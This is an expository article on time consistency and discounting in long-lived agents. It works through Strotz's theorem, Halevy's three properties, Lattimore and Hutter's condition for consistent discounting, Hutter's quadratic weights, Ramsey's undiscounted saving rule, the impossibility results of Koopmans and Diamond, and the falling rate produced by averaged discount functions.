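# Time consistency and the stability of values in long-lived agents

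## What does it mean to be consistent over time?

An agent's preferences, and the plans based on them, are time-consistent if the plan it judges best now is still the one it judges best when the time comes to carry it out, provided it has learned nothing unforeseen in between. In this literature, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a machine. Economists call a lack of time consistency time inconsistency or dynamic inconsistency. The economist Strotz (1955) gave the first formal treatment in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He asked whether someone free to reconsider a spending plan would stick to it even if every expectation behind it came true, and concluded that in general they would not.

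A longer-lived agent has more later selves, and any of them can drop the plans it inherits from earlier ones. The agent also has more consequences to weigh in each decision.

In the standard example, people choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, and many will wait the extra day for the extra $10. When the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, many will take the $100. So someone plans on the $110, but on day 30 the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and they take the $100. This is called a preference reversal because the person's ranking of the two rewards has changed even though the rewards are the same. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, list experiments that found the underlying pattern of choices in both people and pigeons.

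Economists usually describe such choices with a model that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. One part of it is a utility function, u, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The utility function represents the agent's values, meaning what it cares about for its own sake. The other part is a discount function, D, which gives a weight to each reward according to how long the agent must wait for it. An agent deciding at date t then ranks streams of outcomes by the weighted sum

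U(t) = D(0)·u(outcome at t) + D(1)·u(outcome at t+1) + D(2)·u(outcome at t+2) + …

In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, the philosopher Callender compares the discount function to an exchange rate between times. If Homer will give up one donut today only in return for two tomorrow, he values a donut tomorrow at half as much as a donut today.

In Samuelson's own version, called geometric or exponential discounting, the weights shrink by the same factor every period, so D(k) = γᵏ for some γ between 0 and 1. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weights shrink quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. A common formula is D(k) = 1/(1 + κk). This formula produces the reversal if, for example, utility equals the number of dollars and κ is 0.2 per day. Tomorrow's $110 is then worth 110/1.2, or about $92, so the agent prefers $100 now. From a month away, $100 on day 30 is worth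 100/7, or $14.29, and $110 on day 31 is worth 110/7.2, or $15.28, so the agent prefers to wait. A geometric discounter with a constant rate cannot show this pattern, because delaying both rewards by 30 days multiplies both values by the same number.

A long-lived agent rarely knows exactly what it will face, so its plan has to cover many possibilities. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which studies an agent that may be immortal, defines consistency in terms of policies. A policy is a complete plan that gives an action for every possible history of actions, rewards and observations. The agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, the policy that is best by its current weights prescribes the same later actions as the policy that is best by the weights it will use later. This standard is demanding because it covers every environment, including those the agent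 never meets. A hyperbolic discounter that never faces a choice like the one between $100 and $110 is still inconsistent, because it would change its plan if it did.

### Three answers about the same money

Whether a person keeps to a plan depends on how their answers to three questions compare. On day 0, they choose between $100 that day and $110 on day 1. Also on day 0, they choose between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. On day 30, they make that second choice again. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines three properties, each of which requires two of these answers to agree.

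- Preferences are *stationary* if adding the same delay to two dated rewards does not change which one the agent prefers today. The two questions asked on day 0 then get matching answers: either the smaller, earlier sum both times or the larger, later sum both times.
- Preferences are *time-invariant* if preferences over rewards at given delays are the same whatever the date of decision. Someone who takes $100 now over $110 a day later on day 0 does the same on day 30. Halevy speaks of "stopwatch time", because the clock starts from zero at each decision.
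- Preferences are *time-consistent* if the ranking of two rewards on fixed calendar dates stays the same as the date of decision moves. Someone who on day 0 favours the $110 on day 31 still favours it on day 30.

Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. For example, say an agent with stationary and time-invariant preferences chooses $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Because its preferences are stationary, it also prefers, today, $100 on day 30 to $110 on day 31. Because they are time-invariant, it will take the $100 when day 30 comes, so its choice matches its plan, as time consistency requires. The other two combinations work the same way. Each property requires a different pair of these three choices to match, and if two pairs match, the third must as well.

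The general proof adds only notation. Write (x, s) ~ₜ (y, r) when an agent deciding at date t is indifferent between x dollars at date s and y dollars at date r. Stationarity lets us shift s and r together while t stays put. Time consistency lets us shift t while s and r stay put. Time invariance lets us shift all three by the same amount, which comes to the same thing as making the other two shifts one after the other. So for rewards still to come at date t + k,

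(x, s) ~ₜ (y, r) ⇔ (x, s+k) ~ₜ₊ₖ (y, r+k) ⇔ (x, s) ~ₜ₊ₖ (y, r),

where the first step uses time invariance, the second uses stationarity, and the two ends together state time consistency.

The theorem shows that the two answers from day 0 establish little. Someone who wants $100 now, and also wants the $110 on day 31, has preferences that are not stationary, but nothing more follows until day 30. If they then take the $100, their preferences were time-invariant and they have broken their plan. If they wait for the $110, they have kept their plan but their preferences were not time-invariant, perhaps because they were short of cash on day 0. As Callender points out, a so-called static reversal reverses no preference, since the person has only expressed, at one moment, two preferences about two different pairs of rewards.

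The literature has sometimes confused a reversal between preferences recorded at one time with a change in preference over time. Lattimore and Hutter describe people in the $100 and $110 example as switching their choice 30 days later, and cite a 1994 experiment as evidence. Frederick and colleagues list that experiment among those that recorded both preferences at one time. They remark that researchers seem to have assumed, without testing it, that the reversal would also appear across dates. That assumption requires preferences to be time invariant. Halevy questioned students twice, several weeks apart, and found that some students' preferences were not.

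Geometric discounting does not guarantee consistency by itself. Frederick and colleagues describe a person who discounts at a constant rate on each date, but at a different constant rate on different dates. For example, the rate might be 5 percent a day when the person decides on day 0 and 15 percent a day when they decide on day 30. On day 0 the person prefers 110 a day later to 100, both for days 0 and 1 and for days 30 and 31, because 110/1.05 is about 105. On day 30 they prefer the immediate 100, because 110/1.15 is about 96. They abandon their earlier plan even though their preferences are stationary on every date.

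### When "now" moves

Time invariance is nearly the same as having values that don't change, which leads to a puzzle, because an agent can keep the same preferences and still abandon its plan. The philosopher Schwarz describes this puzzle in *Time consistency and stationarity*. His example is an agent whose preferences all refer to its own present (he calls these centred preferences). On day 0, it would rather have $100 now than $110 a day from now, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. On day 30, it would describe its preferences in exactly the same words, but "now" means day 30, so it prefers to take the $100 that day, while its earlier self preferred that it wait for the $110.

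Strotz described the mechanism in 1955. A person can abandon yesterday's plan without an unexpected change of taste or any new information, because they apply the same discount function from a new starting point. *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (Shefrin, 2025) describes this as a moving frame of reference, a term borrowed from physics. Strotz called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the yearly income of an estate, and each year the eldest dies. If every brother favours himself by the same rule, the rule stays the same, but each new head of the family discards the division his predecessor planned.

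The weight an agent gives to a future event can depend on how far away the event is or on its calendar date. Strotz's other example is the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. If I give that pleasure a certain weight because the day is many months away, the weight will probably grow as the day approaches, but if I do so because September 26 is my birthday, the weight stays the same. Plans based on calendar dates therefore don't become inconsistent in this way as time passes.

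Schwarz also shows why time invariance is nearly, but not exactly, the same as having unchanging values. Suppose you like a glass of wine now and then but never two days running. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so you want one today. You also know that you will have wine in nine days, so you want none in ten. Your preferences are not stationary. They are not time-invariant either, because when day 10 comes you will prefer no wine "today". Yet your taste hasn't changed, and you and your later self agree completely about day 10. Your taste only seems to change because the options are described as wine or no wine on a given day, when you care about how the days fit together. Schwarz concludes that if we describe the options as whole histories, including the past, time invariance and time consistency no longer imply stationarity. Halevy's theorem still holds for preferences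 over single dated rewards, which are the ones it covers. But the wine case shows that a failure of time invariance is not always a change in what the agent values.

### Stable plans and stable values

We can therefore ask both whether an agent keeps to its plans over time and whether it keeps its values. The answers can differ, as these four agents show.

| Agent | Do its plans hold? | Do its values hold? |
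|---|---|---|
| Geometric discounter with a constant rate and constant tastes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic discounter with unchanging tastes | No | Yes |
| Agent with a known, fixed lifespan, whose impatience depends on its age | Yes | Yes as regards calendar dates; but its preferences relative to "now" shift, so time invariance fails |
| Agent whose tastes change | No | No |

The agent with a fixed lifespan is the least familiar of these. In the version that Lattimore and Hutter describe, it gives full weight to every reward up to a known date and none to anything afterwards. Suppose the last day that counts is day 30. On day 0, the agent would rather wait until tomorrow for $110 than take $100 today. But if it is asked that same day to choose between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, it chooses the $100, since money on day 31 is worth nothing to it. On day 30 it takes the $100, as it planned.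 The agent has applied the same weights to the same dates throughout, even though it has in a sense grown impatient, since it would wait a day for the extra $10 on day 0 but not on day 30.

*Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2019) includes more lifelike agents of this sort, people who do not know when they will die but know the odds at each age. Their discount rate is an ordinary rate of impatience plus the risk of dying at that age, so it rises as they grow old, yet their plans stay consistent. Strotz began the work of proving exactly which discount functions keep plans consistent.

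The last row of the table needs a qualification, because a change of taste breaks a plan only when the earlier self ranks the later options differently from the self who will live with them. One of Drouhin's examples is a person who gets more out of spending in summer than in winter. This person sets money aside in January for July and is glad to have it when July comes, so the two selves agree even though the taste has changed. But suppose someone saves for forty years to buy a boat and at sixty no longer enjoys the sea. These two selves want different things, and no choice of discount function will reconcile them.

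### Changing one's mind for a reason

People also drop plans because they have learned something new, and that is not inconsistency. Drouhin's definition allows for this by requiring that the choice for a future date not depend on when the agent makes it "in the absence of any new information". A policy specifies what to do after each possible piece of news, so an agent that cancels a picnic because of rain is following its policy.

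In practice, time inconsistency is hard to distinguish from a consistent response to changing circumstances. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about a fifth did when given a surprise chance to choose again at the time of eating. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, construct a time-consistent eater who behaves in much the same way. This eater has a 20 percent chance of feeling gorged next week and preferring the healthy snack by 5 units of utility, and an 80 percent chance of preferring the unhealthy one by 1 unit. A week ahead, the healthy snack is the better choice, since 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. A week later, the eater switches to the unhealthy snack four times out of five, without any conflict between the earlier self and the later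 one.

New information cannot explain every reversal, though. If someone will take the $100 on day 30 whatever happens in the meantime, nothing they might learn can explain why they planned to take the $110. Strack and Taubinsky prove that almost no other pattern of choices can rule out that the agent is consistent and learning as it goes. When the options lie along a scale and the agent likes them less the further they are from its favourite point, an observer who knows the agent's full ranking in advance can rule this out only if the later ranking of some pair of options is *certain* to be the reverse of the earlier one.

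## Which ways of discounting the future keep plans consistent?

Strotz proved in 1955 that if the weight an agent gives to a reward depends only on how long it must wait, its plans are sure to stay consistent only if it discounts geometrically. More than fifty years later, Lattimore and Hutter found the exact condition for agents whose discounting may also change with age, and many more patterns of discounting meet it. One is to give every date the same weight, so an agent can keep its plans without favouring the near future. But if such an agent may live forever, the totals it has to compare are often infinite.

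### From Samuelson to Strotz

Samuelson's formula was a by-product of another project. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that he wanted to measure utility. A choice between two incomes reveals which one a person prefers but not by how much, and Samuelson hoped to infer the strength of the preference from the way people spread their spending over time. To do that he needed some way to compare satisfactions at different dates. For simplicity, he supposed that people discount them at a constant rate π, so that a spending plan x running from date 0 to date b is worth

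J = ∫₀ᵇ U(x(t))·e^(−πt) dt.

The integral is a sum over continuous time, and the weight e^(−πt) is geometric discounting with γ = e^(−π). Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. He also noticed that a person who discounts this way, always counting time from the present, spends at each instant exactly what they planned to spend at the start. This remark compares decisions made on different dates, so in Halevy's terms it is about time consistency, although Fievet reads it as an early statement of stationarity.

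Earlier economists did not expect people to discount the future at a constant rate. The HET Website's *Varying Time Preference* quotes Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who wrote in 1889 that a man who discounts a utility due in one year by 5 percent need not discount one due in two years by 10 percent. He thought that delaying a utility from now until soon could reduce its present value a lot, while delaying it from one distant date to another could reduce it very little.

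In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He saw that if the discount rate varies with distance from the present, generations with the same preferences will weigh the same enjoyments differently. Suppose every generation discounts at a high rate over the first fifty years and at a lower rate after that. People in 1928 will compare enjoyments in 2000 with enjoyments in 2050 at the lower rate, but people in 2000 will compare them at the higher rate, because for them these are the first fifty years.

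Strotz turned this observation into a theorem. The argument is easiest to follow in whole days, so let D(k) be the weight on a reward k days away, with D(0) = 1.

1. On day 0, the agent plans how to divide something between day k and day k+1. The division depends on the relative weight of the two days, which is D(k+1)/D(k).
2. On day k, the agent can divide it again. Day k is now today and day k+1 is tomorrow, so their relative weight is D(1)/D(0), or simply D(1).
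3. If the two ratios differ, the agent will want to move something from one day to the other. So its plans hold in every case only if D(k+1)/D(k) = D(1) for every k.
4. Write γ for D(1). Then D(2) = γ·D(1) = γ², D(3) = γ·D(2) = γ³, and in general D(k) = γᵏ.

The converse is immediate. With geometric weights, the relative weight of two neighbouring days is γ whenever the agent works it out.

Strotz's own proof uses continuous time and an agent with a fixed stock to use up by a certain date. Marginal utility is the extra utility from using one more unit. The best plan makes discounted marginal utility the same at every date, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving a unit from one date to another. Marginal utility must therefore rise along the plan at the same proportional rate as the discount weights fall. When the agent plans again at a later date τ, the weight on date t is D(t −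 τ) instead of D(t). The old plan is still best only if the weights fall at the same proportional rate at a delay of t − τ as at a delay of t. This must be true for all t and τ, so the rate must be constant.

One of Strotz's footnotes mentions a man who must ration fresh water on an ocean voyage. Suppose that he has 77 litres for three weeks and that his utility in each week is the logarithm of the litres he drinks. His best plan is then to divide the water in proportion to the weight he gives each week. If he discounts hyperbolically with κ equal to 1 per week, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and he plans to drink 42, 21 and 14 litres. After the first week he has 35 litres left, but the remaining weeks now have weights of 1 and 1/2, so he changes the plan to about 23 and 12 litres, leaving less for the last week than he intended. If he instead halves the weight each week, he plans to drink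 44, 22 and 11 litres. After the first week he has 33 litres left, which he divides into 22 and 11, as planned.

The result extends beyond the example with water and logarithmic utility. Strotz showed that utility may depend on the calendar date, on many goods at once, and on what the agent consumed earlier or will consume later. The limits on what the agent can do may be arbitrarily complicated. The present date must enter the problem only through the discount function. The agent then keeps its plan if the new weights are the old ones all multiplied by the same positive number. Keeping the dates in the same order of importance is not enough. The sailor's hyperbolic weights always put earlier weeks first, yet he changes his plan.

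A constant discount rate can still produce inconsistent plans if it applies to people's lifetime utilities rather than to consumption at each date. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, describe a government that discounts the lifetime utilities of successive generations at a constant rate. If this rate differs from the one its citizens use within their own lives, the government's weights on consumption at different dates are a mixture of two geometric patterns. This mixture is not itself geometric, so the government will not keep to its plan.

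Strotz saw no reason why people would naturally discount the future at a constant rate. The economist A. C. Pigou had compared our view of the future to looking through a defective telescope, and Strotz asked why the defect should produce a constant rate in particular.

### Weights that change with age

So far the weights have depended on the delay alone. Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use a new list of weights at every step of a life that may never end. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that the agent, deciding at date k, gives to a reward at date t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

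dₖ(t) = αₖ·d₀(t) for every date t from k onwards.

The agent may make all its weights larger or smaller as it ages, but it has to keep them in the same proportions.

Such an agent keeps its plans because rescaling the weights doesn't change how it ranks policies. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of expected rewards, so multiplying every weight by αₖ multiplies the value of every policy by αₖ. If αₖ is 1/2, two policies worth 8 and 6 by the original weights are now worth 4 and 3, and the first is still better. The argument also holds when outcomes are random, because the sum uses expected rewards.

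The other half of the proof starts from an agent that keeps its plans in every environment and shows that its weights must have this form. It is enough to consider a choice between a reward at date t₁ and a reward at a later date t₂. We can set the two rewards so that the agent is indifferent by its original weights. If the ratio of the two weights has changed by date k, the agent will no longer be indifferent, and a tiny adjustment to one reward can make it plan one choice and later make the other. For example, suppose the original weights on the two dates are 0.6 and 0.3, the weights at date k are 0.4 and 0.1, and the agent can have 0.49 at the earlier date or 1 at the later one. By the original weights the options are worth 0.294 and 0.3, so the agent plans to wait. By the new weights they are worth 0.196 and 0.1, so it takes the earlier reward. An agent that always keeps its plans must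 therefore have the same ratio of weights for every pair of dates, which means that a single number αₖ rescales the whole list.

Strotz's theorem follows from the condition. If weights depend only on delay, then d₁(t) = D(t − 1), so the condition requires D(t − 1) = α₁·D(t). Each weight is then the previous one divided by α₁, which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/α₁.

The general theorem also shows that an agent can discount consistently by choosing any list of weights for the calendar dates and keeping it for life. An agent could give Monday a weight of 1, Tuesday 0.2 and Wednesday 0.9, and it would never break a plan. Apart from rescaling, every consistent way of discounting has this form. Consistency therefore allows any relative weights between dates, as long as the agent doesn't change those proportions later.

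Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, recommends a weight of 1/t² on the t-th step of the agent's life. He wanted an agent that becomes more farsighted as it ages. A geometric discounter's horizon stays the same length. With a factor of 0.95, half of its remaining weight falls within the next 14 steps at any age, and for any such horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Under the 1/t² weights, half of the remaining weight at age k falls within roughly the next k steps. Hutter remarks that people seldom plan further ahead than about as many years as they have lived.

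A choice between $100 and $110 a day later shows how this differs from hyperbolic discounting. On the first day of its life, Hutter's agent weights that day by 1 and the next by 1/4, so it takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow. It weights days 31 and 32 by 1/31² and 1/32², so $110 on day 32 is worth about $103 on day 31, and it plans to wait. A hyperbolic discounter may make the same two choices on day 1, but it would then switch to the $100 when day 31 came. Hutter's agent still waits, because on day 31 it uses the same weights, 1/31² and 1/32².

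The table compares this method with the five that Lattimore and Hutter discuss.

| Discounting | Weight at date k on a reward at date t | Are plans consistent? | Is the sum of the weights finite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^(t−k), with γ below 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t−k)) | No | No |
| Constant horizon | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | No | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 before a known date m, then 0 | Yes | Yes |
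| None | 1 | Yes | No |
| Quadratic in age | 1/t² | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters for an agent with no fixed lifetime. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the weights have a finite sum, then every policy has a finite value. A hyperbolic discounter lacks this guarantee because its weights shrink towards zero too slowly to have a finite sum. Raising those weights to a power slightly above 1 makes the sum finite, but the plans remain inconsistent. An agent with a fixed lifetime avoids both problems, but it must know in advance when its rewards will stop counting. Geometric discounting requires no such date, and it can naturally be interpreted as a constant chance of dying at each step.

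### The agent that always waits

Under both constant-horizon and fixed-lifetime discounting, the agent counts some stretch of the future in full and ignores the rest. With a constant horizon, the end of that stretch moves forward with the agent instead of staying at a fixed time. Lattimore and Hutter use constant-horizon discounting to show how badly an inconsistent agent can do.

At each step the agent can cash in or wait, and it can cash in only once. Cashing in after n delays pays (n+1)/(n+2), so the payment is 1/2 at once, 2/3 after one delay, 3/4 after two, and so on towards 1. Suppose the agent counts only this step and the next, and gives them equal weight. At the start, it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and plans to wait once and then cash in. At the next step, it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 a step later, so it waits again. Because the next payment is always larger than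 the present one, the agent keeps planning to cash in at the next step but never does, and it earns nothing.

A geometric discounter with a factor of 0.9 values cashing in after n delays at 0.9ⁿ·(n+1)/(n+2). This works out as follows.

| Delays | Payment | Discounted value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

It therefore plans to cash in after two delays. It follows through, because cashing in at that point is worth 0.75, while waiting one more step would be worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

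Some inconsistent agents avoid this trap, including a hyperbolic discounter with κ equal to 0.2 per step. At the start, a payoff of 2/3 at the next step is worth about 0.56 to it, more than the 0.5 on offer, so it waits. One step later, a payoff of 3/4 at the following step would be worth about 0.63 to it, less than the 0.67 it can have at once, so it cashes in as planned. The agent with the constant horizon waits forever because it values a payoff equally at this step and the next, so any improvement, however small, is worth a delay.

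Programmers have nonetheless built many agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead, especially for games such as chess. Lattimore and Hutter observe that these agents seldom show serious inconsistency in practice. They presume this is because few strategic games reward delay as their example does.

### How much harm does a small inconsistency do?

No real agent calculates its discount weights perfectly, and even a geometric discounter has to round them, which may change their proportions. Lattimore and Hutter show that small changes cause small losses. They measure the loss by regret, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of what the agent will actually do, both judged by the agent's original weights.

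They then need a measure of how far apart two lists of weights are. Let Δ(j, k) be the sum of the absolute differences between the weights used at date j and those used at date k, over all the dates that still lie ahead of both. With rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem is that

regret ≤ ε + Δ(0, T) + Δ(0, 1) + Δ(1, 2) + … + Δ(T−1, T).

Here T is the first date after which at most ε of the original plan's expected value, by the original weights, is still to come. Two policies' rewards on any date can differ by at most 1. So if an agent chooses by new weights instead of old ones, its loss by the old weights is at most the distance between the two lists of weights. The terms from Δ(0, 1) to Δ(T−1, T) add up these possible losses across steps.

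Doubling all the weights doesn't change any choice, so we should rescale the lists to match as closely as possible before comparing them. A perfectly consistent agent then has distances of zero and no regret.

The bound is useful for an agent that discounts geometrically but looks only 100 steps ahead to save effort. This agent is inconsistent because one more date comes into view at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, that date has a weight of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The terms of the bound add up to about 0.0005, while a perfect run of rewards would be worth about 10. For the agent that counts only this step and the next, the bound gives no useful guarantee, because the date that comes into view at each step counts in full. Neighbouring lists therefore differ by 1, which is more than the agent could earn from cashing in.

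Small differences can still add up over a long life, because the sum has a term for every step until T. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which nearly all of this possible loss occurs. Their agent gives no weight to the present and the same small weight δ to every later date before T. It can settle at any point and then collect a reward close to 1 at each step, and the rewards are very slightly higher the later it settles. By waiting, it loses only the present reward, which has no weight, so it keeps waiting until almost no time is left. It could have collected nearly T rewards, each worth about δ by its original weights, but it gets only one. With δ equal to 0.001, the loss is around 0.1 if T is 100 and around 1 if T is 1,000. To limit its loss to the same amount, a long-lived agent therefore has to keep its weights closer to the right proportions than a short-lived one does.

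### Weighing every date equally

An agent that gives every date the same weight is consistent, and Ramsey thought that a nation should do this. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. He objected to pure time preference, which means giving an enjoyment less weight merely because it comes later. His objection still allows valuing a future pound less than a present one, since people may be richer by then and get less out of a pound, or may be able to earn interest on the present pound in the meantime.

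Even a low rate of pure time preference has large effects over long periods. In Ramsey's illustration, an enjoyment counts for twice as much as the same enjoyment a hundred years later and four times as much as one two hundred years later, which requires a rate of only about 0.7 percent a year.

Without discounting, however, the totals may grow without limit. A reward of 1 every day adds up to infinity, and so does a reward of 1/2 every day, so comparing the totals gives us no reason to prefer the first. Ramsey argued that there is a highest rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, that a community can reach or approach by building up its wealth. To avoid infinite totals, he proposed that the community minimize the total amount by which its enjoyment falls short of Bliss over all time. This total can be finite even though the community goes on forever, because the shortfall shrinks as wealth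 accumulates.

His rule for saving follows from an argument that he credits to John Maynard Keynes. Suppose the community is saving z pounds this year. If it saves one pound less, it reaches every later stage of its progress 1/z of a year later than it would have. It therefore spends 1/z of a year more at its present level of enjoyment and 1/z of a year less at Bliss. On the best plan this loss exactly equals the utility of spending the pound, and so

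amount saved × marginal utility of spending = Bliss − present enjoyment.

Ramsey applied this rule to a family with an income of £500 a year, using made-up utilities in which Bliss is 8, spending £200 a year gives 3, and an extra pound at that level adds about 1/60. If the family spends £200 and saves £300, the saving multiplied by the utility of an extra pound is 300/60, or 5, which equals the gap between Bliss and the family's current utility. Ramsey admitted that this is far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. The rule gives full weight to an endless future, so even a small permanent improvement can justify a large sacrifice now.

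The method works only if some plan keeps the total shortfall finite. Strotz pointed out that Ramsey's equal weights become meaningless if a fixed stock of goods has to last for endless generations. Suppose the stock is 1,000 tonnes of ore, and each further tonne a generation uses is worth less to it than the last. Equal weights then favour equal shares, but an equal share of 1,000 tonnes among infinitely many generations is zero. There is no best plan, because any plan that gives ore to some generation could be improved by spreading the ore more thinly.

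The choice between cashing in and waiting has the same defect. An undiscounted agent always prefers cashing in after n+1 delays to cashing in after n, so no policy is best, and an agent that waits whenever waiting looks better will wait forever. An agent with discount factor γ waits after n delays only while (n+2)² is less than 1/(1−γ). If γ is 0.999, it cashes in after 30 delays and receives about 0.97. Raising γ can bring the amount it receives as close to 1 as desired, provided that γ stays below 1.

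We might try comparing running totals instead, and call one stream of rewards better if its total is eventually ahead and stays ahead. This correctly ranks 1 a day above 1/2 a day. But it cannot rank a stream that pays 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on against one that pays 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, because the stream with the larger total changes at every step.

Lattimore and Hutter mention that one can also do without a discount function by considering only environments in which expected rewards shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The environment can then represent both the agent's preference for early rewards and the risk of delay. But this approach doesn't provide a way to value an endless future in which rewards do not shrink.

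### The results of Koopmans and Diamond

Perhaps the problem is adding up rewards at all. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started by assuming only that an agent ranks endless programmes of consumption and that some utility function represents the ranking. As HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains, the numbers given to the programmes do not matter as long as they put the programmes in the right order. Koopmans then added a few simple postulates, three of which are the most important here.

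- Continuity: a small change in a programme makes only a small change in its utility.
- Sensitivity: what the agent consumes in a given period makes some difference.
- Stationarity: if two programmes begin with the same first period, removing that period and moving everything else forward does not change which one is better.

From these and some further conditions, he proved that the agent must be impatient, at least for broad classes of programmes. An impatient agent prefers to have the better of two outcomes first.

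When utility is a weighted sum, stationarity requires the weights on later periods to keep the same proportions when everything moves forward, so the weights must be geometric (1, γ, γ², …). If the utility of every period rises by a tiny amount ε, continuity requires the total to change only slightly. The total rises by ε/(1−γ) if γ is below 1, but by an infinite amount if γ is 1 or more, however small ε is. So γ must be below 1, which means that later periods count for less.

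Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined what several sets of axioms imply about impatience. The paper's best-known result is that equal treatment conflicts with two other requirements that look equally harmless, which are continuity and the requirement that a stream becomes better if some date gains and no date loses. Equal treatment requires that a stream stays exactly as good if any finite number of dates swap their utilities. This is Ramsey's principle stated without sums.

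If continuity means that streams which become alike at each date must also become alike in value, the conflict takes only a few lines to prove. Start with a stream that has 1 unit of utility at the first date and nothing afterwards:

(1, 0, 0, 0, …).

The stream (1, 0, 0, 0, …) is exactly as good as (0, 1, 0, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, 0, …), and any other stream with a single unit at some date, because equal treatment ignores when the unit arrives. As we move the unit later, the value at any given date eventually becomes zero and stays there, so these streams approach (0, 0, 0, 0, …). Continuity then implies that the first stream is no better than the stream of zeros. But the first stream has more at one date and no less at any other, so it must be better.

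One objection is that this sense of continuity is already biased against the far future, since it treats a benefit as shrinking to nothing when it is only postponed further and further. Diamond also used a stricter measure, in which the distance between two streams is their largest difference at any one date. A stream with one unit, however late, is then always at distance 1 from the stream of zeros, so the short proof fails, but the conflict remains. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra later proved that, even without continuity, no rule that assigns a number to every stream can both treat all dates equally and always count a gain as an improvement.

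These theorems prove that nobody can have everything on the list, not that Ramsey was wrong about ethics. A defender of equal treatment may choose to leave some pairs of streams unranked. The economist Kenneth Arrow, by contrast, accepted the force of Koopmans's argument, perhaps rather reluctantly, according to Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018). They reply that a utilitarian can treat everyone equally if the number of people who will ever live is uncertain, since later people then get less weight only because they may never exist.

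### Average reward

An agent with no fixed end could also judge a policy by its average reward per step, defined as the limit of the average over the first m steps as m grows without bound. A reward of 1 at every step scores 1, a reward of 1/2 at every step scores 1/2, and no step counts for more than any other.

The problem, Hutter explains, is that the average ignores any finite stretch of time. A reward of 1 a day forever has the same average whether it starts today or after a thousand years of nothing. An agent that cares only about its average therefore never has a reason to begin today, and Hutter calls immortal agents lazy. A one-off reward also adds nothing to the average over an endless life. In the choice between collecting a reward and waiting, every policy therefore has an average of 0, and taking 3/4 after two delays scores no better than waiting forever.

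Some reward streams have no long-run average. Hutter's example is a reward of 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. Each run is longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and about 2/3.

Hutter's main result connects average reward with discounting. Dividing the discounted value of all rewards from age k onwards by the total remaining weight gives a weighted average of future rewards. If this weighted average converges as k grows, and the plain average of the rewards also converges, the two limits must be equal. This holds for any stream of rewards and any weights that have a finite sum and never rise from one date to the next.

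The average reward and the discounted value of the future may not both converge. If rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average converges to 1/2. But a geometric discounter with a factor of 0.9 values the future at about 0.53 when the next reward is 1 and at about 0.47 when it is 0. Its valuation alternates forever because the agent never looks far enough ahead for the differences to cancel out. With quadratic weights, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and either both the average and the discounted value converge or neither does. This is part of Hutter's case for quadratic weights. An agent that uses them keeps its plans, gives every policy a finite value, and considers more of the future as it ages.

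However, the agent does not treat all dates alike. Until it reaches its hundredth step, it gives that step a hundred times the weight of its thousandth, so Ramsey's objection applies to it too. If the dates are generations instead of steps in a single life, someone has to decide which generation counts as the first.

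## When does a falling discount rate break plans?

A discount rate can fall with distance even if nobody has hyperbolic tastes. Averaging several geometric discount functions produces a falling rate, although an agent using any one of them would keep its plans. Whether an agent that uses the average keeps its plans depends on why there are several functions. If they represent its beliefs about a risk it cannot observe, the agent learns about the risk as time passes and keeps its plans. But a group that averages the tastes of different people, giving each person's taste the same weight at every date, will drop some of its plans even when nobody has learned anything new.

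### Why the average rate falls

Take one discount function with a yearly rate of 1 percent and another with a yearly rate of 5 percent. If both count equally, the weight on a reward k years away is

D(k) = ½·(1/1.01)ᵏ + ½·(1/1.05)ᵏ.

The rate between year k and year k+1 is D(k)/D(k+1) − 1, which works out as follows.

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Rate over the next year |
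|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 0.820 | 0.377 | 0.598 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.087 | 0.348 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.008 | 0.189 | 1.1% |

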